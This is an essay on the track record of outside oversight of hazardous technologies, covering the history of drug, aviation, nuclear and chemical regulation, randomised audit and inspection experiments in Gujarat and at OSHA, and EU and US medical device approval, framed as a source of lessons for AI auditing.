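# The track record of outside oversight of hazardous technologies, and what it implies for AI

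## What outside oversight is and how four industries came to have it

Outside oversight is the checking of a firm's products or conduct by a body the firm does not control, whether a government agency or a private auditor. In the United States, civil aviation, medicines, nuclear power and industrial chemicals all came under such oversight during the twentieth century. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to accept some of it. Some let outside groups test their models, usually under private contracts. Six companies are due to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments.

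People who want more outside oversight and people who want less both appeal to history. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, and that firms "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in many industries. Critics of oversight cite regulators in the same industries who ended up serving the firms, and useful products that arrived late or never. To judge between them, we need to know what the overseers did and how to tell whether it worked.

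### The forms it takes

Auditors classify audits by who performs them. A company checking its own products performs a first-party audit, and a customer checking its supplier performs a second-party audit. A third-party audit is performed by an organisation that is neither, and the result goes to someone who relies on it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes in *Outsider Oversight*, and they use a stricter test, calling oversight external only if the checker has no employment or contract with the firm. An auditor hired by the company may therefore be a third party without being an outsider. This test is probably too strict for a history of oversight, because firms have paid for much of the checking that people ordinarily call independent, but it is a reason to watch who pays the auditor.

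Checks also differ in when they happen and in whether the checker can stop a product or activity. Premarket approval means that a product may not go on sale until an overseer has accepted evidence about it. For medical devices in the EU, the overseer is often a notified body, a private organisation that a government designates and the manufacturer pays. Licensing with inspection means that a firm needs permission to operate and that inspectors keep checking it afterwards. Delegated certification means that the manufacturer's own staff do part of the approval work. Accident investigators explain the causes of harm after it has happened.

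Two other arrangements are borderline cases of outside oversight. Under self-regulation, an industry association sets the standards and checks that firms meet them. The firms control the association collectively, though no single firm does. Under liability, a company is free to act but must pay for the harm it causes, and an insurer that covers this risk has a reason to examine the company before selling it a policy.

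| Form | Who checks | Who usually pays | Power to stop the activity | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Agency or notified body | Taxpayers, applicants | Yes, by withholding acceptance | Before sale |
| Licensing with inspection | Agency | Taxpayers, licence holders | Yes, by refusal or suspension | Before and during operation |
| Third-party audit | Agency or private auditor | Often the audited firm | Only if someone acts on the report | Usually at intervals |
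| Delegated certification | Manufacturer's staff under a regulator | Manufacturer | Yes, with the regulator's authority | Mostly before sale |
| Accident investigation | Public board | Taxpayers | No | After an accident |
| Self-regulation | Industry association | Member firms | Limited to pressure or expulsion | Varies |
| Liability with insurance | Courts and insurers | The firm, in damages and premiums | Indirect, by making the activity costly | Insurers before harm, courts mostly after |

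Real regimes combine these forms, and how they combine them matters more than what they are called. Raji and colleagues found wide variation even among third-party audits. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private bodies test children's toys, and whether the overseer is public or private usually determines whether the firm pays for the oversight. Understaffed agencies also tend to choose which firms to inspect based on complaints or risk scores, so two firms under the same law may be inspected at very different rates.

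### Four origins

Until 1938 a company could sell a new medicine in the United States without testing whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze. Its laboratory had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people in 15 states died. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none; the agency would have had no case if the label had said "solution".

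A reform bill that had by then been stuck in Congress for years passed in June 1938. It required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own legal history, describes this as premarket approval, but a drug could still go on sale if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. Congress ended that in 1962, when it required the agency to approve a new drug before it could be sold and manufacturers to prove effectiveness as well as safety. The change was prompted by thalidomide, a sedative that had caused birth defects abroad. FDA's *Part III* calls the episode a disaster narrowly averted at home.

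Aviation began differently because its leaders asked for a regulator. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action on safety. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for promoting the industry as well as licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The department began delegating almost immediately, naming 57 private doctors in February 1927 to examine pilots. Today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts them as its first designees.

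Thirty years later, the arrangement was failing. The civil aviation agency inside the Commerce Department was weak and short of money, and FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reports eighty midair collisions in the country from 1950 through 1955. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Controllers did not separate traffic in that airspace, so the crews were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The law-review note *Air Law* records that a presidential adviser proposed an independent agency in May 1957, but that Congress acted only after two more collisions, between military and civilian aircraft, in the spring of 1958. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency that August. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had also written the safety rules until 1958, continued to investigate accidents until a separate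 safety board took over that work in 1967.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making weapons, promoting civilian reactors and protecting the public from them. Walker and Wellock, official historians of the AEC's successor agency, judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that these three jobs "proved to be incompatible". The AEC's licensing system did have some rigour. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a second licence to load fuel, and a panel of outside experts reviewed each application. In 1956, however, the commission let a consortium start building an experimental type of reactor despite the panel's reservations.

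A worse problem arose in late 1970 and early 1971, when researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and the model differed in other ways, so the results were largely inconclusive. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, and the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the congressional committee that supervised it. The AEC was responsible for both developing nuclear power and regulating its safety, which critics compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon also wanted a new agency, but his aim was to speed up licensing after the oil embargo of 1973. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate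 administration.

No comprehensive law covered industrial chemicals before the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The government did not have a list of the chemicals in use; when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiled one, it contained more than 60,000. A White House council had called for legislation in 1971, and Congress then argued for five years, mainly over whether the EPA should screen new chemicals before sale. *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a legislative history from 1977, reports that the industry was divided. Dow Chemical opposed any law. Rohm and Haas, then in litigation over the deaths of workers, backed a fairly strict bill. The main trade associations accepted that some new authority was necessary but tried to narrow it.

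The hardest fight was over cost. Dow forecast $2 billion a year and the EPA at most $141.5 million, while Congress's accounting office felt "least uncomfortable" with $100 million to $200 million and said that nobody had counted the benefits. The final compromise was weaker than drug law in one respect. A manufacturer had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but did not have to send test data (Auer, Kover and colleagues, *Toxic Substances*, 2016). If the EPA did nothing, production could begin, whereas the 1962 drug law kept a product off the market until the FDA approved it.

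Of these measures, only the first aviation law came at the industry's request. The drug laws and the 1958 aviation law followed a disaster or a near miss, and the chemicals law followed a run of slower harms from substances such as asbestos, mercury and vinyl chloride. No accident prompted the split of the AEC, which came five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Most of the ideas also predated the disasters. A drug bill was before the Senate four years before the elixir went on sale, and the plan for an aviation agency was a year old when Congress took it up. The deaths changed how long legislators felt able to wait. This history calls for some caution, because the agencies or their former staff wrote much of it, and an agency has an obvious reason to begin its story with the people who died before it had its powers.

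### How an overseer can fail

A firm knows more about its own product and conduct than its overseer does, which economists call information asymmetry. The 1976 Act required companies to report new evidence of substantial risk immediately, because of concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers such as the liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers. A regulator can have the same advantage over its own overseers. In 1971 the AEC knew about the cooling tests while its overseers in Congress did not.

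Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The stock example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". The economist George Stigler later argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. An essay in ProMarket reasonably disputes the claim that this happens "as a rule".

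Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They note that Olney's letter shows what one interested man expected of the commission, not what it did. Their definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, the AEC's favouring of reactor builders looks more like the result of a bad mandate than like capture, because Congress had instructed it to promote them. An industry's request for regulation doesn't prove capture by itself either, since airlines wanted the 1926 law and passengers presumably gained from it too. The definition is hard to apply, and Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that there are no agreed measurements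 or warning signs for identifying a captured agency.

Even an honest and well-informed overseer makes two kinds of error. A false approval lets through something harmful, as when an agency licenses a reactor whose emergency cooling would not work. A false rejection blocks or delays something beneficial. AEC commissioner Willard Libby feared this second error in 1955, when he said that unnecessary regulation might stop nuclear power before it got started. Reviewing the same evidence more strictly reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, while better evidence can reduce both. False approvals are easier to see. The elixir's victims were known by name and their doctors grieved for them, whereas patients who die waiting for a drug seldom learn that it existed.

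### Why success is hard to measure

The worst accidents are rare, so a short record without one is weak evidence of safety. Suppose meltdowns occur independently at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is e^(−*rn*), which stays above 5 per cent for any *r* up to roughly 3/*n*. In 1971 the United States had 11 nuclear plants in operation. Assuming one reactor per plant, a year without a meltdown could not rule out, at that 5 per cent threshold, a rate as high as one per reactor every four years. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 reactor-years would have taken about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

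Engineers tried to overcome this by calculation. A study that the AEC commissioned in 1972 traced the chains of failures that could lead to a severe accident and estimated how likely they were. Its final version, in 1975, concluded that nuclear risks were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics replied that it had left out many possible paths to an accident, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. Such estimates are useful for finding weak points in a design, but they are a much less reliable measure of how much safety the regulator has added.

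The larger difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the oversight. Ballentine credits the 1938 law with saving the country from thalidomide, and she may be right, but nobody can observe an America without that law. Auer and colleagues, all writing for an association of former EPA staff, report that since 1979 the agency has received over 50,000 notices of new chemicals and has regulated or required testing of more than 30 per cent of them. These figures measure the agency's activity, but no one knows how many of those chemicals would have hurt anyone.

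Technology and other pressures also improve safety while a regulator is at work. Radar was spreading through air traffic control before the 1958 agency existed. In the late 1960s nuclear plants were discharging warm water that could harm fish, and the AEC maintained that it had no authority over the problem. Congress eventually provided the authority, but Walker and Wellock give more weight to the utilities' decision to build cooling towers once lawsuits, delays and bad publicity cost more than the towers. Comparing the rivers before and after the law would therefore overstate the law's effect.

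Timing makes such comparisons even less reliable. If legislators act after an unusually bad spell, the following years will tend to be closer to average, and so look better, even if the new law does nothing.

The surviving evidence also covers failures more fully than successes. Failures produce hearings, lawsuits and archives. The dispute over emergency cooling alone filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. When an inspector makes a plant replace a bad valve, the record is a line in a maintenance log. Walker and Wellock think this imbalance skewed the AEC's reputation, because public quarrels over its weakest decisions obscured the requirements its regulatory staff had imposed despite the industry's protests.

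## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

A regulator that cannot visit every firm can choose which ones to visit by lottery. The firms not chosen show roughly what would have happened to the others without a visit, a comparison that most histories of oversight lack. Economists have studied such lotteries among polluting factories in India and dangerous workplaces in the United States.

### Auditors who depended on their clients

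In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in western India, created a system of third-party pollution audits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year. Most of those discussed here were textile factories that hired private auditors. The auditor visited in three seasons, for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest in plants hiring their own auditors, so it limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to decertify auditors who filed false reports.

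The safeguards did not help much. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that before their experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audit reports were unreliable. The board thought the reports were inaccurate, so it reviewed them only as a formality. Industry then sued to abolish the scheme, arguing that the board never followed up on the reports, and lost. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements.

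The researchers and the board took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed a private audit, and put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each treated plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are independent repeat measurements used to test whether an auditor reported truthfully. Each back-check covered the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20 per cent but not where the next one would be. In the second year their pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least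 accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of the untreated plants to see how the old system was working. They did not warn the auditors or share the results with the board.

The auditors had been making up numbers. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93 per cent of the untreated plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks put 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. If the plants had really been aiming just under the limit, the back-checks would have bunched there too. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because it costs less to write down a safe number than to measure a very low one. Across all pollutants, the back-checks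 found 56 per cent of readings within the limits, and the auditors' reports overstated that share by 29 percentage points.

Under the new rules this false compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still put 39 per cent of the treated plants' particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules, of which there were 15 in the second year, reported more violations at the treated plants than at the untreated ones, so the improvement can't have come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

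Treated plants also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found it 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, where the legal limit was 30, so a fifth of a standard deviation is a lot. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

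The cuts also came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's pattern of punishment, which left moderately dirty plants with little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when it was up to one and a half times the limit.

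The effect is concentrated among extreme polluters, so a few readings strongly influence the average. Capping the top half per cent of readings shrinks the fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top one per cent shrinks it to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations, and they are probably right. But an estimate that nearly halves when one per cent of readings are capped is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Their estimate of the benefits, about $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, is even less certain, and they call it far from definitive.

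### When does a false report pay?

The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would have any effect alone.

Suppose an auditor is deciding whether to invent a favourable report. Let *S* be the cost of measuring, which she saves by inventing the numbers. Let *B* be what the plant gives her in return, whether a bribe or next year's contract. If *p* is the chance that someone exposes her and *L* is what she then loses, a false report pays when

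*S* + *B* > *p* × *L*

Several of these quantities come from the study, including its estimate of 26,000 rupees per audit for travel, sampling and laboratory costs. The losses in the table below are based on the assumption that an exposed firm with one team loses a full year's work, or 15 audits. Under the old system, an auditor who measured nothing kept nearly the whole fee of 24,000 rupees, while under the new one an honest auditor made 19,000 after costs.

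| Rupees per audit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring cost saved (*S*) | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Next year's contract, lost after an honest bad report (*B*) | 24,000 (invented assumption) | 0, as the plant cannot choose |
| Chance of exposure (*p*) | 2% (invented) | 20%, if every back-check exposes a lie |
| Loss if exposed (*L*) | 360,000 (assumes a year's work) | 285,000 (assumes a year's work) |
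| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | 7,200 | 57,000 |
| Net gain from lying | 42,800 | −31,000 |

Under the old system, honest reporting would have been more profitable for auditors only if the chance of a false report being exposed was above 14 per cent, and nobody was repeating their measurements. An honest auditor charging the average price lost about 2,000 rupees on each audit. Under the new system, a plant would have to offer a bribe of more than 31,000 rupees to get a false report, more than it used to pay for the entire audit.

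The parts of the scheme depend on each other. Without back-checks, the chance of exposure drops to the invented 2 per cent and lying becomes profitable again, despite the higher fee. If plants could still choose their auditors, the prospect of next year's contract would again give auditors a reason to lie, and the margin in favour of honesty would fall from 31,000 to 12,000 rupees. If auditors expected to lose their work after only half of failed back-checks (another invented figure), a bribe of just over 2,500 rupees would be enough to make lying profitable. In the first year the scheme's rules included no penalty for failing a back-check, so auditors had to guess what would happen.

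By the same arithmetic, the accuracy bonus looks too small to work alone. The gap between the best and worst rates of pay was 17,500 rupees, less than the 26,000 an auditor saved by staying at home. Yet reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Perhaps it mainly affected auditors who were already taking measurements but understating the results, since they could report honestly without paying more in laboratory fees. Or perhaps it made the back-checks more believable, because the researchers explained the formula by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings. The timing alone can't settle this, because the bonus started everywhere at once.

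The board adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the evaluation, the board's leadership approved changes in 2012, and a revised scheme dated January 2015 included random allocation, a preset fee and re-checking by academic auditors. A national clean-air plan later encouraged other states to copy the scheme. 3ie treats the adoption as the study's impact and gives no figures for false reports or emissions under the revised scheme. Those figures would be useful because Duflo and colleagues measured only two years and warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

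### Twice as many inspections

During the same period, the researchers tried the more obvious remedy of having some of Gujarat's plants inspected more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly when they doubled the rate of government inspections at these plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

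The researchers' explanation is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on plants it suspected. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, and the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties on milder offenders.

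The researchers then modeled how the regulator chose its targets and used the model to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure deserves less confidence than the experimental result because the model assumes that the regulator aims its visits to cut pollution as much as possible, which would be wrong if the regulator spared its friends. However, the inspectors did observe the shortage of extreme violators among the random visits. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

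The audit reform, like the added inspections, barely changed the compliance rate, so the two experiments show less clearly than they seem to that better audits work and more inspections don't. The reform's benefit was that plants far over the limit polluted less. The experiments do support a narrower point about randomness, which is that choosing auditors at random broke the tie between auditor and client, while choosing inspection targets at random made no use of what the inspectors already knew.

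### Workplace inspections in the United States

American studies of workplace safety point to modest benefits from inspections, including random ones. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Both estimates are imprecise, and the data are reasonably compatible with reductions as small as about 2 per cent in injury rates and 8 per cent in costs (the lower ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals). The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or business survival, though a sample of this size could miss small losses.

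The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a much larger lottery. From 1999 to 2014, it listed workplaces with unusually high injury rates for inspection each year. When a local office lacked the staff to visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and OSHA's software picked that many at random. The same three economists studied the draws from 2001 to 2010, which covered 13,251 workplaces.

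The researchers limited their own discretion over the analysis. Before looking at which workplaces OSHA had drawn, they ran 500 simulations with fake draws and chose the statistical method that most reliably found no effect where there was none. They published their plan in July 2015 and an amended version in January 2016.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funded the work, reports that in the planned analysis, being drawn by lottery for inspection reduced serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) by 3 per cent over the year of the draw and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Arnold Ventures calls this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. However, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the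 published account of the same lottery, puts the fall at 9 per cent over five years.

| Source | Fall in serious injuries | Period | Effect of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold Ventures | 3% (p = 0.07) | Year of draw and next three | Being drawn |
| Arnold Ventures | 4% | Year of draw and next three | Being inspected, ignoring later inspections of undrawn workplaces |
| Johnson and colleagues, online appendix | 3.5% (standard error 1.7) | Year of draw and next four | Being drawn |
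| Johnson and colleagues, published estimate | 9% | Five years | Being inspected |

Most of the difference arises because some drawn workplaces were never inspected and some undrawn ones were inspected later, often after appearing on another year's list. By the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78 per cent of the drawn workplaces and 28 per cent of the undrawn ones. The draw had therefore raised the chance of an inspection by only 50 percentage points, so a plain comparison of the two groups captures about half the effect of a visit. Dividing 3.5 per cent by 0.5 gives an estimated effect of 7 per cent. The published 9 per cent comes from a separate estimate of the effect of an inspection itself. The 4 per cent figure is low because it makes no allowance for undrawn workplaces that inspectors visited later.

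The larger number therefore measures the same experiment differently and does not strengthen the evidence. An estimate of 3.5 per cent with a standard error of 1.7 is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and the planned analysis narrowly missed significance. The economists had extended the follow-up by a year because inspectors were visiting fewer of the workplaces that had not been drawn than expected. This was a sensible reason, and they recorded the change. On this evidence, an inspection probably prevents between 4 and 9 per cent of serious injuries for a few years, though an effect close to zero remains possible. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, the three economists compare the 9 per cent with California's 9.4 per cent and conclude that the benefits are widespread. The similarity is weaker support than it seems,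 because the California figure covers injury rates in general and the federal one counts only serious injuries.

The injury figures also call for care because employers reported them themselves, and the study did not include routine back-checks at every workplace. An inspection might frighten a manager into keeping fuller records, which would hide a real improvement, or into leaving injuries out, which would create a false one. Johnson and colleagues note that OSHA audited a random sample of employers' returns and found little misreporting. When they dropped every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the effect of being drawn rose slightly, to 4 per cent. These checks are reassuring, but they protect less well against misreporting than having a second person take independent measurements.

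Even the small effect would justify the agency's spending. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and, by the more cautious estimate, prevented 0.8 serious injuries. The economists put the social cost of each injury at about $41,600 in 2005, so the benefit was about $33,000, or roughly ten times the cost to the agency. This comparison leaves out whatever employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

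Inspections seem to benefit only the workplaces inspected. Workplaces with injury rates just above OSHA's cutoff for its main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below. But among workplaces that were not inspected, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between those on either side of the cutoff, so the threat of inspection apparently had no effect. This is a weak test of deterrence, because OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list and usually changed the cutoff each year, so managers had little chance to react. If the result holds more widely, it limits what inspectors can achieve, because OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee.

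That makes the choice of targets important, as it was in Gujarat. OSHA picked workplaces by their injury rates two years earlier. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by choosing those predicted to have the most injuries. These estimates also come from simulations, and OSHA never tried either method. In both countries, though, how much an inspection achieved depended heavily on what the regulator knew beforehand.

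### Harms too rare for a lottery

All these experiments dealt with harms that happen constantly. Workplaces not drawn for inspection in the federal study averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, or about 60,000 a year in a sample of that size. Even with that many injuries, the effect of inspections was barely detectable.

Suppose the harm is an explosion that strikes one workplace in 10,000 each year (an invented rate), and that inspections prevent half of such explosions. Without inspections, 13,251 workplaces would have six or seven explosions over five years. If the lottery assigned half the workplaces to inspection, the researchers could expect about three explosions in the uninspected group and fewer than two in the inspected group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they would need roughly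 940,000 workplace-years, about 14 times as many as in the federal study. A hundred nuclear reactors with the same accident rate would have to run for more than 9,000 years to match that total.

Researchers could count smaller mishaps instead of disasters, but only if the same precautions prevent both. A plant can reduce cuts and falls without testing a relief valve that has not opened in twenty years. Inspections may also be harder to target. Gujarat's regulator knew roughly which plants were heavy polluters because such plants show signs of it every day, but a plant heading for its first disaster may show no warning signs.

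Back-checks have a similar limit. They worked in Gujarat because a second team could repeat a reading with the same kind of instrument in the same pipe ten days later. A second engineer who reviews a reactor design gives another opinion, so a disagreement between the two reviewers doesn't show that either lied.

The experiments also compared more or better oversight with ordinary oversight, and none included a group with no oversight. In Gujarat, the same board regulated the treated and untreated plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in each group. Honest audits gave the board better information about which plants to punish. More honest reports might change nothing where no one is prepared to punish bad results.

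## Drug and device approval compared across countries and rules

Countries with different rules have often reviewed the same product at about the same time, although no government has assigned its drug laws at random. Comparing these countries covers rarer and more serious harms than the field experiments could. The comparisons are also easier to misread, because companies choose where to sell first and countries differ in more than their rules.

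### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 people could buy it across Europe and South America and in Canada. That September its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier, as her first review.

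The FDA still had only 60 days to object. But if a reviewer told the company that its application was incomplete, it had to resubmit with more data, and the 60 days began again. Kelsey kept asking for more data, under growing pressure from the company. The Independent recounts that a German newspaper reported the drug's link to deformities in children in November 1961, and that the drug was off the German market within ten days. Richardson-Merrell dropped its American application four months later.

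The drug injured more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 in Germany, and The Independent counts about 2,000 in Britain. In the United States it injured about 17. Some of their mothers had taken samples that doctors handed out while the drug was still experimental, and others had got it abroad.

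Estimating how many injuries the FDA prevented requires adjusting the gap between 2,500 and 17 for time on sale and population. Germans could buy thalidomide for four years. If Kelsey had let the first 60 days run out, Americans could have bought it for about one year before the German news broke. The United States had a little over three times West Germany's population, so at the German rate, one year of sales would have injured roughly 2,000 American children. This estimate is crude, since sales might have grown faster or slower than in Germany, but it is about a hundred times the actual number.

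Accounts credit both the reviewer and the rules with keeping thalidomide off the US market. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* calls it a stroke of luck that the application reached Kelsey. The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that "the law did work in this case". If both accounts hold, the law mattered most because of where it put the burden of proof.

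To hold up thalidomide in 1960, Kelsey only had to find the company's evidence inadequate. She didn't have to show that the drug injured the unborn, which no one could have done at the time. But under the same law, the drug would have been cleared for sale if a busier or more trusting reviewer had done nothing for two months, and we can't tell from a single case how likely that was.

### Devices approved first in Europe

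Medical devices allow a comparison across hundreds of products. For the riskiest devices, the FDA generally expects evidence of safety and effectiveness from randomised trials, which assign patients to the device by chance. In the EU, the maker picks a notified body to certify that the device is safe and performs as intended, and smaller trials are usually enough.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that notified bodies approved between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, regulators or makers had issued safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27 per cent), against 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 per cent). After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory pathway and company size, they estimated that the rate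 for EU-first devices was 2.9 times the rate for US-first devices (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The order in which the EU and the United States approved a device is a poor measure of how strictly either reviewed it, so earlier EU approval is weak evidence that notified bodies passed devices the FDA would have stopped. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, of the 206 devices approved in both places, 40 per cent entered the United States by a route that mainly requires a device to be equivalent to one already on sale, with a median delay behind the EU of one month. Another 21 per cent went through a full new premarket approval, where the median delay was 36 months. A device in the larger group could count as "EU-first" because the EU approved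 it a few weeks sooner.

The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that never gained American approval in the period. Some of their makers may never have applied, perhaps because the companies were small or their products were weak. The adjustment for company size accounts for only part of this.

Earlier release is harder to account for. Devices launched early in their development probably have more undiscovered faults wherever they are launched, and the researchers, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), link early introduction to a higher risk of harm. But the EU's lighter requirements are one reason companies could launch there early, so adjusting fully for early release would remove part of the effect of the rules.

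Alerts also depend on someone noticing and publishing a problem, and European authorities published little. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes researchers who asked 192 manufacturers selling in Britain about devices under safety alerts and got the requested data from four. If European problems were harder to find, the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

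The Boston Consulting Group's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011) reports device companies' concern that stricter European approval might do little for patients. It found no difference in recalls for devices sold in both Europe and the United States. That comparison leaves out every device the FDA kept off the American market, so it can't show whether refusing those devices helped patients. The FDA replied with 12 devices that were approved in Europe but not in the United States. Four had caused significant harm, and eight would have failed the FDA's effectiveness standard. Because the FDA chose these cases, they show that some refusals were right, but not how many were wrong.

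### What the extra stent trials were worth

The evidence above doesn't compare the harm avoided with the benefit of having devices sooner. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to do so for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, using hospital purchases from 2004 to 2013.

European doctors had far more stents to choose from, but American doctors had better evidence. On average, 39 stents were on sale in the EU and 11 in the United States, and those that reached both markets arrived in the EU ten months earlier. The median stent entering the United States had been through two trials with 1,313 patients in total. Only a fifth of stents entering the EU already had a published trial, with a median of 280 patients.

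Grennan and Town tested whether the larger American trials gave doctors useful information by comparing two groups of stents sold in the EU, those also going through American trials and those that were not. When the stents first went on sale, doctors' use varied from stent to stent about as much in one group as in the other, which suggests that there was as much to learn about each group. Over the next two years, average use of the stents in American trials rose and the variation narrowed. Neither change was clear in the other group. One stent, CoStar, looked promising in small early studies, but its European sales collapsed after the large American trial found it less effective than its rivals.

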